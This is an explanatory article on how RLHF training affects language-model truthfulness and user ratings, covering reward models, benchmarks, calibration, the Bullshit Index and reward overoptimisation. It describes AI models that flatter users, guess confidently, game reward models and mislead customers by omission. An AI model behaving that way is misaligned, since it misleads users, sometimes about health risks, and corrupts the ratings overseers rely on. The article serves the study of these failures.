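# How training on human feedback affects the truthfulness of language models and the ratings users give them

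## How human feedback training works, and what ratings and truthfulness mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare or score answers, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The method became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, and it remains a standard stage in building chatbots. Developers use it for qualities they cannot easily write down as a rule, such as a helpful tone or a sensible level of detail. They also use people's ratings to judge whether the training has worked. A model's ratings can rise because its answers have become more accurate or more pleasing, and these two causes are hard to tell apart.

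One example illustrates most of the distinctions. Suppose a woman who takes a prescription medicine has a party that evening and asks a chatbot whether the medicine is safe with alcohol. She hopes it is, but the correct answer is no.

### From text predictor to chatbot

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Given the beginning of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model supplies George W. Bush and then continues with fragments about executive orders and gambling law. Asked about medicine and alcohol, such a model might produce a pharmacist's warning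 or a forum post by someone who drank and felt fine, since the web contains both. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that a model should be aware of a misconception that half of all people hold, but should not assert it half of the time.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and developers train the model to imitate those answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of the pipeline that became standard, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen by a screening test, and built a fine-tuning set of about 13,000 prompts. However, written demonstrations are expensive, and for properties such as tone or politeness there is no single correct response to imitate. Liu, Shi and Sun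 (2026) add in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

In pairwise comparison, the fine-tuned model produces several answers to the same prompt and a person ranks them. For a yes-or-no question about a medicine, one answer might be a warm yes with advice to drink plenty of water, and another a flat no. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.

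The preferred answer need not be correct. Lambert stresses that it is only better than the alternatives on the screen, which may all be wrong. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly record only which answer was preferred, so a strong objection to a dangerous error counts no more than a mild preference for a tidier layout.

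### The reward model and the penalised objective

From the comparisons developers train a reward model, which predicts which answer people would prefer. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that returns a single number, the reward. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects these numbers to people's choices. For a prompt x and two answers y₁ and y₂ with rewards r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂), it gives

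P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Two answers with equal rewards each win half of the time. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices that people actually made are as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

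The formula contains only the difference between two rewards, so adding 100 to every answer's reward would not change its predictions. As Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons can therefore determine only relative rewards, and no level of reward marks an answer as true. The formula also treats all raters as if they shared one set of preferences, although real raters differ in expertise, attention and values. Suppose three of four raters do not know about the medicine's interaction with alcohol and prefer the warm yes, while the fourth is a pharmacist and prefers the no. The reward model that best fits these choices gives the false answer a reward that is higher by log 3, or about 1.1 points.

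The last stage is optimisation. Developers adjust the language model to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the model in training, y is an answer that it generates to a prompt x, and π_ref is the starting model, normally the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. The first term is the average reward. The second penalises drift from the starting model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π / π_ref) over the new model's answers. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the new model produces more answers that the starting model would seldom have given. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only for answers resembling those in its training data. Without it, training can lead the language model to very different answers that score highly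 only because of a weakness in the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty also preserves variety and stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

The objective has an exact solution, in which the probability of each answer is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). If the starting model gives the two answers about the medicine with equal probability, the optimal model with β at 1 gives the false yes three times as often as the no, which matches the raters' split. With β at 0.5 the ratio is nine to one, and with β at 0.1 it is about 59,000 to one. Real training stops short of this optimum, but a weak penalty still pushes a majority opinion among raters towards near-certainty in the model's behaviour. The penalty depends on the model's distance from the starting model, regardless of whether an answer is false.

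Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm in the original pipeline, generates new answers during training, scores them with the reward model and changes the language model in small, bounded steps. Rafailov and colleagues derived direct preference optimisation (DPO) from the same objective. DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons, without a separate reward model or new answers. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model.

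People take no direct part in the optimisation stage of the original pipeline. Ouyang and colleagues ran it on about 31,000 prompts without human labels, and the reward model scored the replies in place of the contractors. Developers can then collect new comparisons of the improved model's replies. RLHF is now only one part of what Lambert and others call post-training. Developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to, for example, a mathematical problem. A program can seldom check the reply to a question like the one about the medicine. Other language models also supply some of the comparisons, and the balance between human and machine judgments in the leading models is not public.

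### Who gives the feedback

Annotator feedback consists of judgments by paid raters who follow written guidelines. These guidelines can include truthfulness as a criterion and still rank it below another. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to prioritize helpfulness in the judgments used for training, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. Annotators have no personal stake in the answer, but they did not write the prompt and have to guess what its author wanted. They may also be tired or lack the relevant expertise.

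Such lapses are hard to detect. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) contrasts preference annotation, where two annotators can legitimately prefer different answers, with image labelling, where a true label typically exists. The medicine question does have a true answer, but the annotator is asked for a preference, so a check against true labels can't catch a rater who picks the false yes.

User feedback consists of judgments by the people who use a product. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) list several signals: a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, whether the user continues the conversation, the mood of the next message, and whether the user comes back the next day. For Meta's assistant, they chose the heart that a user can attach to a reply. About one reply in a thousand receives one. They present the heart as a practical proxy and do not claim that it measures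 users' true satisfaction.

A user knows what she wanted better than any annotator could, but she follows no rating guidelines, and her hopes can influence her judgment. If she asks whether she can drink at a party while taking a medicine, she may send a heart for a reassuring yes before she has had her first drink. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on improving chat models in production, also describes users who don't press thumbs-up when a model asks a clarifying question, but do so for a later, concrete answer or when exchanging thanks and good wishes at the end of the conversation. A reward model that learns from those clicks favours long replies over a useful question such as "Which medicine?"

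Users can also make pairwise comparisons. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes collecting them through a comparison mode, in which a chatbot shows two answers and the user picks one. The method also estimates how attentive each user is, because some people click casually. A study of "human feedback" may therefore pair any kind of judge with any form of judgment.

### What a rating records

The phrase "user ratings" can refer to several different measurements.

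| Measure | What the person does | What a high figure means |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preference | Picks the better of two answers to the same prompt | The answer beat the alternative on offer; both may be false |
| Satisfaction rating | Scores how good or pleasing an answer or conversation was, or clicks a thumb or a heart | People liked it, with no check of its accuracy |
| Approval rate | Judges whether each answer is correct | The judges believed a large share of the answers |

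A model's win rate is the share of pairwise comparisons, over many prompts, in which raters prefer its answer to another model's. Quality scales can be harder to interpret. On an illustrative five-point scale in Lambert's textbook, the top grade goes to an answer that is correct, clear and notably helpful, so the score mixes accuracy with clarity and helpfulness, and a rise in the average could come from any of them. Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors grade overall quality from 1 to 7 and mark separately whether an answer contained made-up information, which keeps the two judgments separate, at least in principle.

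The approval rate comes closest to measuring accuracy because judges are asked whether each answer is correct, but it still measures what they believe. If judges accept 80 answers out of 100 and only 60 are correct, the approval rate is 80% and the accuracy is 60%. Persuading them to accept ten more wrong answers would raise the approval rate to 90% without changing the accuracy.

### Truthfulness, honesty, calibration and sycophancy

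A model is truthful when its statements match the facts. The medicine is not safe with alcohol, so a model that says it is is untruthful on this point, whatever the cause.

A model is honest when its statements match what it internally treats as true. Suppose a user asks whether a medicine is safe to combine with another substance, and the correct answer is no. A model whose training data contained a mistake about the medicine might internally treat the combination as safe. If it answers yes, it is being honest even though the answer is false. Answering no would be dishonest, even though that answer is true. A model that internally treats the combination as dangerous but still answers yes is both dishonest and wrong. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to measure honesty, but they saw no way to infer a model's beliefs from the outside, so they measured truthfulness instead.

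Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers take the confidence from the model's wording ("I am 90% sure") or compute it from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. When a calibrated model is 90% confident, it is right about nine times in ten. Measuring calibration requires answers to many questions. A model can be wrong often and still be calibrated if its confidence is low on the questions it tends to get wrong.

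Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. In the example, a sycophantic model might give a neutral questioner the warning but give the hopeful woman permission. To detect sycophancy, a tester has to ask the question both ways and check whether the answer changes when only the user's wishes have changed. A single false yes does not establish sycophancy, because the model might have given everyone the same answer.

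### What a rater can reward

An annotator who looks up the medicine can reward the true answer, but one with no medical training and no time to look it up can judge only by the text, including its tone, detail and apparent certainty. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) hypothesizes that people are more likely to believe a confidently worded statement, and that they may take complex language as a sign that the writer is knowledgeable and the content therefore correct.

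The case for human feedback rests largely on the idea that recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. This is plausible for a poem, or for a sum that the rater can redo, but much less obviously true for a medical claim, where recognising the right answer may take the same knowledge as giving it. A rater who cannot check an answer can reward only how it looks. The reward model then learns to score answers by their appearance, and optimisation makes answers with that appearance more common. How often this happens depends on how many answers raters can and do check, and researchers cannot work that out from a rise in ratings without a separate measure of truth.

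## How truthfulness is turned into a number

Most measures of truthfulness compare a model's answers with reference answers that researchers prepared. They differ in which questions they use, who or what compares the answers, and how they score "I don't know". That last choice alone can reverse a ranking of models. A few measures instead compare what a model claims with what it appears to believe, regardless of whether the claim is true.

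### Questions that invite misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. It has 817 questions in 38 categories. Most questions are a single sentence, and they include what happens if you smash a mirror or crack your knuckles a lot. The researchers wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tried them on the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, and threw out those the model consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 similar questions without trying them on the model.

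An answer is truthful in this test if it asserts nothing false, by roughly the standard of a scientific article or Wikipedia. "Seven years of bad luck" counts as false even though it is a traditional belief. "No comment" and "I don't know" count as truthful, so a model that answers "No comment" to all 817 questions scores 100%. The test therefore also scores informativeness, which is whether an answer reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. The best model in Lin and colleagues' main comparison, GPT-3 with a prompt encouraging truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. A human participant with internet access scored 94% and 87% on the same measures. If a study reports only truthfulness, a rise in the score may mean that the model has learned to say less.

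In the multiple-choice version, the model doesn't write an answer. Instead, the tester computes the probability the model assigns to each reference answer, true and false, and the score is the true answers' share of the total. Suppose a question has two true answers, with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, and two false ones, with 0.06 and 0.01. The true answers hold 0.03 out of 0.10, so the model scores 30%. A stricter variant gives credit only if the single answer marked as best is more probable than every false one, and the model would score zero on this question. Both variants take little compute and need no judge. However, they measure the probabilities a model assigns to prewritten answers, and a chatbot may write an answer that isn't among them.

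Lin and colleagues judged the written answers themselves and also trained a smaller GPT-3 model to do it. Its verdicts matched the human ones on 90–96% of answers from models left out of its training data. Some of the reference answers are also disputable. One outside researcher disagreed with 7% of a sample of 100, and Lin and colleagues marked 6% of another's answers as false, though they suspect that the outside researchers made some of the mistakes. A gap of a few points between two models is therefore weak evidence that one is more truthful.

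The choice of questions limits what the score can show. The questions target one weakness and were selected using one model from 2020. A model's resistance to familiar misconceptions doesn't show how it handles obscure dates. The questions have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have been trained on them. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (October 2026) still cites the test to illustrate how models reproduce misconceptions, but its own experiments use short factual answers.

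### Short answers with one right answer

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 factual questions, each with one short reference answer. According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), another language model compares each reply with the reference and grades it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Numerical replies must be right to the last significant figure of the reference, so if the reference is 120,000, 115,000 is correct and 113,000 is not. In *Introducing SimpleQA*, OpenAI estimates the error rate of the questions and reference answers at about 3%.

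The automatic grader also makes errors. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version of the test, keeps the three grades but reports that graders disagree about long replies, for instance when a model gives the right name and then adds information or corrects an assumption in the question. Some tests instead require the reply to exactly match one of a list of accepted answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that a valid answer may be missing from the list, so a failed match does not prove that the model made something up.

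*Cortex* (October 2026) still uses the three grades. Its judge marks a reply "not attempted" if it is too vague to make a factual claim, but "incorrect" if it is incomplete. Judges could easily disagree about which replies are vague and which are incomplete. A larger limitation is that the test covers only questions with a short, undisputed answer. That would include "Is this medicine safe with alcohol?" but not "How should I manage my condition at a party?"

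### How abstention changes a ranking

Many tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that under such binary grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers. Of two models with the same knowledge, the one that guesses when the other abstains will score higher. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used binary grading with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth used a ten-point scale on which, in their reading, an admission of ignorance might still score below a fair answer containing a fabrication. Developers choose between models and training methods partly by benchmark scores,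 and the researchers argue that this is why confident false answers survive the later stages of training.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which announced the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, declined 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The table applies several scoring rules to these results and to an imaginary model that never answers. The last two rows show points per 100 questions.

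| Scoring rule | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Never answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (correct out of all questions) | 22% | 24% | 0% |
| No false answer (TruthfulQA's rule) | 74% | 25% | 100% |
| Correct out of attempted | 46% | 24% | undefined |
| F-score | 30% | 24% | 0% |
| One point off per wrong answer | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| Three points off per wrong answer | −56 | −201 | 0 |

Accuracy is the only measure on which the older model scores higher. Subtracting 0.05 points for each wrong answer would be enough to put the newer model ahead.

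*SimpleQA Verified* uses the F-score as its main metric. This is the harmonic mean of the first and third rows, which equals 2C / (N + A) for C correct answers among A attempts at N questions. It only weakly discourages guessing, because one more attempt raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is above half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 30% therefore gains, on average, from any guess with more than a 15% chance of being right.

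Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and giving one point for a correct answer, none for abstaining, and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For example, when t is 0.75, the penalty is three points, so the expected score for answering is 0.2 when p is 0.8 and −0.2 when p is 0.7.

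Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this in a later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*. They ran SimpleQA on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a simple safeguard. Under the safeguard, the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. On ordinary questions, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested. At a penalty of zero, where there is no reason to abstain, the model instead picked the better of its two answers. At penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

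The proof about incentives is sound and, as its authors say, trivial, but it doesn't measure how much of the guessing in current models comes from benchmarks. The experiment shows that accuracy scores make a useful safeguard look bad, but not that developers have rejected safeguards for that reason. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models, on the grounds that annotators often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, but that claim needs its own evidence. Comparisons of a model before and after RLHF should include all three shares, because new caution can both lower accuracy and raise the share of answers with nothing false in them.

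### Checking a long answer claim by claim

A biography or a page of medical advice can contain thirty statements, some true and some false, and a single grade hides the mixture. *FActScore* (2023) breaks the text into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and checks each one against a chosen source such as an encyclopedia. The score of one answer is

f(y) = (number of atomic facts in y that the source supports) / (number of atomic facts in y),

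and a model's score is the average over the prompts it responds to. People can do both steps, but this is slow and expensive, so language models usually do them instead. *OpenFActScore* (2025) provides an open-source version.

*OpenFActScore* also states three assumptions behind the measure: whether the source supports a fact is beyond debate, every fact carries the same weight, and the source does not contradict itself. The second assumption causes the most trouble when scoring advice. An answer about the woman's medicine would score 90% if it gave nine correct facts about dose, maker and storage and one false statement that the medicine is safe with alcohol. The score also depends on the source, because a true statement that the encyclopedia leaves out counts as unsupported.

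FActScore measures precision, the share of a model's statements that the source supports. It does not penalize omissions, so a model can raise its score by writing less. An answer that listed the nine harmless facts and never mentioned alcohol would score 100%. FActScore excludes refusals from the average, whereas TruthfulQA gives them full credit and a binary test gives them zero. Training that makes answers longer may lower the score because the model adds lower-confidence statements, even if all the earlier statements are still there and still true.

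### Calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) turns calibration into a single number. The tester sorts the answers into groups, or bins, by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N the total. Suppose a model is 90% confident in 50 answers, of which 40 are right, and 60% confident in another 50, of which 30 are right. The gaps are 0.10 and zero, and the ECE is 0.05.

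If the same model, with the same 70 correct answers, reports 70% confidence every time, its ECE falls to zero, but a user can no longer tell the safer answers from the riskier ones. A low ECE shows only that confidence matches accuracy on average within each bin. The result also depends on how many bins the tester uses, and it can differ depending on whether the tester measures confidence from the model's wording or from its token probabilities.

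Kalai and colleagues argue that a truthful model has to be badly calibrated in one weak, purely statistical sense. Pretraining pushes a model to match the frequencies of the text it learns from, and a model that does this well is calibrated in that sense. Asked for an obscure birthday, it will spread its probability over many plausible dates and usually give a wrong one. To avoid all such errors, a model must depart from those frequencies, for instance by saying "I don't know" far more often than its training text does. A loss of calibration after training is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of calibration the researchers measured. Kalai and colleagues suggest testing the model's behaviour instead, by asking the same questions with several stated confidence thresholds and checking whether the model answers only when its chance of being right meets the threshold.

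### The Bullshit Index

None of these measures can tell a lie from an honest mistake. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, try to do so with an index named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech produced with indifference to truth. They record two things about each of many statements. The belief p is the probability that the model gives to the statement being true. Researchers obtain it by putting the statement to the model as a multiple-choice question and reading the probability of the first token of its reply. The claim y is 1 if the model tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it tells the user that it is false, as judged by another language model that reads the reply. The Bullshit Index is then

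BI = 1 − |r|, with r = [(μ₁ − μ₀) / σ] · √(q(1 − q)).

Here r is the point-biserial correlation, which is the correlation coefficient when one variable takes only two values. μ₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it claims are true, μ₀ is its average belief in those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of its beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claims are true. An index near 1 means that the model's claims are almost uncorrelated with its beliefs.

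Take six statements in which a model's beliefs are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so that σ is 0.31.

| The model claims "true" for | μ₁ | μ₀ | r | BI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first three statements | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| The first five | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| The last three only | 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.96 | 0.04 |

The first model is sincere and the second oversells. The third asserts whatever it believes to be false, and gets the same index as the first. Liang and colleagues intend this, since a liar keeps close track of the truth, but it means that a low index can indicate either honesty or lying, depending on the sign of r.

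If the overselling model claims all six statements are true, the index is undefined, because no statements remain from which to compute μ₀. This is a problem because a model that says yes to everything is the clearest case of the indifference the index is meant to detect, and training for customer satisfaction pushes models toward that behavior.

The index also doesn't measure accuracy. If all six statements were false, the first model would still score 0.04. A perfectly sincere model doesn't always score near zero either. A model with beliefs spread evenly from 0 to 1 that claims "true" whenever its belief exceeds one half has an r of 0.87 and an index of 0.13. Two equally sincere models can therefore get different scores only because one is more certain of its views.

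Comparisons before and after training are also hard to interpret because the training that changes a model's claims may change its answers to the belief question. A model that has learned to reassure customers may begin to answer "Yes" to the researchers as well. Its measured beliefs and its claims would then move together, and the index could fall while the model became less reliable. A general change in how the model answers multiple-choice questions could also raise the index. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty. They report that the index rose after RLHF in their shopping experiments, but interpreting that rise depends on the belief question measuring the same thing before and after training.

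Finally, the index tends to rise when the beliefs in the sample vary little. A narrow range gives stray claims more influence, although shrinking all the differences in proportion would leave r unchanged. Suppose the model with the six beliefs claims "true" for the first three statements and, by mistake, for the fifth, where its belief is 0.2. The index over all six is 0.32. Over the last three alone, with beliefs of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the average belief is 0.2 for both kinds of claim, so r is zero and the index is 1.

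This matters for the most striking scores in the paper, 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o. They come from BullshitEval, the paper's own set of 2,400 scenarios in which an assistant recommends a product or gives advice. The calculation used only scenarios that stated a negative fact, such as the high risk of an investment fund, and counted a claim as "true" if the assistant disclosed that fact. A model that has read the fact in its instructions should give nearly every such statement a high probability, which leaves little variation in belief. An ideal assistant, which discloses every fact, would have no index at all. Leaving out the fact also counted as a claim of "false", although omitting a risk is different from denying it. The scores may show that the models often left out defects for reasons unrelated to how confident they were that the defects existed. They are poor evidence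 of a general indifference to truth, and they are not comparable with an index from scenarios that mix good and bad facts.

The two printed scores don't match the correlations given beside them, −0.48 and −0.13, which by the formula would yield indices of 0.52 and 0.87. Correlations of −0.048 and −0.013 would yield the printed scores, and the other four pairs in the table are out by the same factor of ten, so the error is probably in the correlation column. If the indices were wrong instead, GPT-4o-mini would show a moderate tendency to withhold the facts it was most confident about, rather than near-total indifference. These figures are from the July 2025 preprint, which the project page for *Machine Bullshit* still cited in January 2026.

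### Labels for misleading language

An assistant can mislead a customer without saying anything false. In one of the paper's examples, a customer insists on a vacuum cleaner with a certain filter. The assistant recommends the cheapest model and praises its price and bagless design, without mentioning that the listing doesn't specify the filter. To catch such replies, Liang and colleagues used a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to check whether any of four labels applied to each reply. They then asked 1,200 people to label replies from 30 scenarios, with ten people for each combination of scenario and label.

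| Label | What it marks | Agreement among people (Krippendorff's alpha) | Judge against human majority (Cohen's kappa) | Judge's accuracy against majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent, persuasive language with no substance | 0.18 | 0.41 | 70% |
| Paltering | Literally true statements that mislead by omission | 0.11 | 0.39 | 70% |
| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement | 0.03 | 0.21 | 83% |
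| Unverified claims | Confident assertions without evidence | 0.18 | 0.80 | 90% |

Alpha and kappa both correct for chance agreement, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The people barely agreed with each other on any label, and least of all on weasel words. When ten people disagree this much, another ten might well produce a different majority, so the judge's agreement with the majority is weaker evidence than it appears. For weasel words, accuracy is 83% but kappa is only 0.21, because nearly all the replies received the same verdict and a judge can score well by repeating it.

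The study offers some evidence in the judge's favour. The judge agreed with the participants in every case where at least 80% of them agreed with one another, though these are by construction the easy cases. In a second study, 300 people read the judge's verdicts and reasons, and 89–96% of their responses endorsed them, but the authors acknowledge that seeing the verdict first probably swayed the participants. Paltering poses a special difficulty because participants in the main study saw only the conversation, so they may not have known which facts the assistant had left out.

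The labels can also apply to good answers. The judge's instructions list "might", "could" and "some" as typical weasel words, but a careful answer needs such words when the evidence is uncertain. For example, "This medicine might make you drowsy" can be the best calibrated way to describe a side effect. A rise in weasel words after training may therefore reflect either evasion or a more honest statement of doubt. An "unverified claim" may also turn out to be true. Of the four labels, paltering is closest to what a misled user would complain about, but it is also one of the two on which the judge and the human majority disagreed in three cases out of ten.

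## Theory: how ratings can rise while accuracy does not

The optimisation stage of RLHF trains a language model to get higher scores from the reward model, and those scores can rise without its answers becoming more truthful. Researchers have worked out several conditions under which the increase comes from false answers, and most of these conditions follow from the penalised objective described earlier.

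### Reweighting the model's own answers

The exact solution of that objective keeps the same set of possible answers as before training but changes their probabilities. Each answer's new probability is its starting probability times exp(reward/β), divided by Z, the sum of these products over all answers.

Suppose the starting model is asked whether the medicine is safe with alcohol, and it gives a plain and correct no 50% of the time, an agreeable but false yes 20% of the time, and "I don't know" 30% of the time. Let β be 0.5. If the three answers have rewards of 1.0, 1.5 and 0, the multipliers are 7.4, 20.1 and 1. Multiplying the starting shares by these gives 3.69, 4.02 and 0.30, and dividing each product by their total of 8.01 gives the new shares. The last row of the table shows the new shares if the first two rewards are swapped.

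| | Correct no | False yes | "I don't know" | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 20% | 30% | 0.80 (0.95 if swapped) |
| After, if the false yes has the higher reward | 46% | 50% | 4% | 1.21 |
| After, if the correct no has the higher reward | 85% | 12.5% | 2.5% | 1.40 |

Mean reward rises by 0.41 in the first case and 0.45 in the second, so a developer who saw only the reward could not tell which model had become more accurate. The KL divergence from the starting model would not help either, because it is 0.35 in the first case and 0.33 in the second.

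The optimal model's mean reward must exceed the starting model's by at least β times the optimal model's drift, because the starting model has zero drift and is always an available solution. Real training only approximates this optimum, but a rising reward curve is still evidence only that the optimisation is working.

Accuracy can also rise and then fall as the penalty weakens. An answer's share grows while its reward is above the model's current average reward and shrinks once the average exceeds it. If the false yes has the higher reward and β is 1, the correct share is 53%, slightly higher than before training, because both definite answers have become more common and "I don't know" less common. The correct share falls to 46% at β = 0.5 and 25% at β = 0.25. A developer who checked accuracy only at β = 1 would report an improvement, although the share of false answers had already risen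 from 20% to 35%.

So far the reward has represented people's ratings. In practice, the reward model may predict raters' preferences badly, or it may predict them well while the raters prefer false answers. Ratings rise along with the reward only in the second case.

### When the reward model misjudges the raters

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In RLHF this takes the form of overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it stands for stops improving or gets worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quickly this happens in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of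 answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the system returns the one that the proxy scores highest. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b as constants fitted separately for each method, the gold score followed

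R(d) = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n, and R(d) = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

Both curves rise, peak and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly and returns to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

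Larger proxies and more comparisons delayed or reduced the fall, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, so it had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Random error in the proxy explains only part of this pattern. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score. An answer that scores two points above average on the proxy is then, on average, one point above average on the gold score, so the gold score still rises, but half as much. Gao and colleagues explain the fall in the gold score by pointing to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training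 data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when it no longer improves the answer.

The same pattern appears in DPO and related methods, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the curve remains uncertain. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimization.

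Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that, if gold rewards are normally distributed, the gain in gold reward is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold rewards and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because finding a better answer is like looking for the highest of many random draws, where each further improvement takes far more draws than the last. When the data are the limiting factor, the number of comparisons has to be roughly squared to raise the ceiling by 41%. Allowing more drift than the data support brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation.

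Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward grew roughly with √log M, much more slowly than √M. The data do not always distinguish √log M from log M, and log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy when the labels were noisy. They reweighted or selected from existing answers rather than training a language model, and they have not yet tested the rule with human preferences.

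The KL penalty protects against errors in the reward only under some conditions. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the reward as true quality plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are not very rare, a model can get an enormous reward while barely drifting from the starting model and being no better than it. Suppose an answer has an erroneous reward of one million and a starting probability of one in a million. Raising that probability to one in a thousand adds about 1,000 to the mean reward but produces a KL divergence of only 0.006.

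The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested mostly appeared to be light-tailed. The best example they found when searching for text with an unusually high reward was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would mean a divergence of 13, and would raise the mean reward by only about 0.02. They prove that when errors are light-tailed, weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit, but only if the error is independent of quality. They doubt that this independence holds in practice. It does not hold in the medicine example, where the error is a bonus for the false answer. Half of the answers there still end up false, even though the rewards are all modest.

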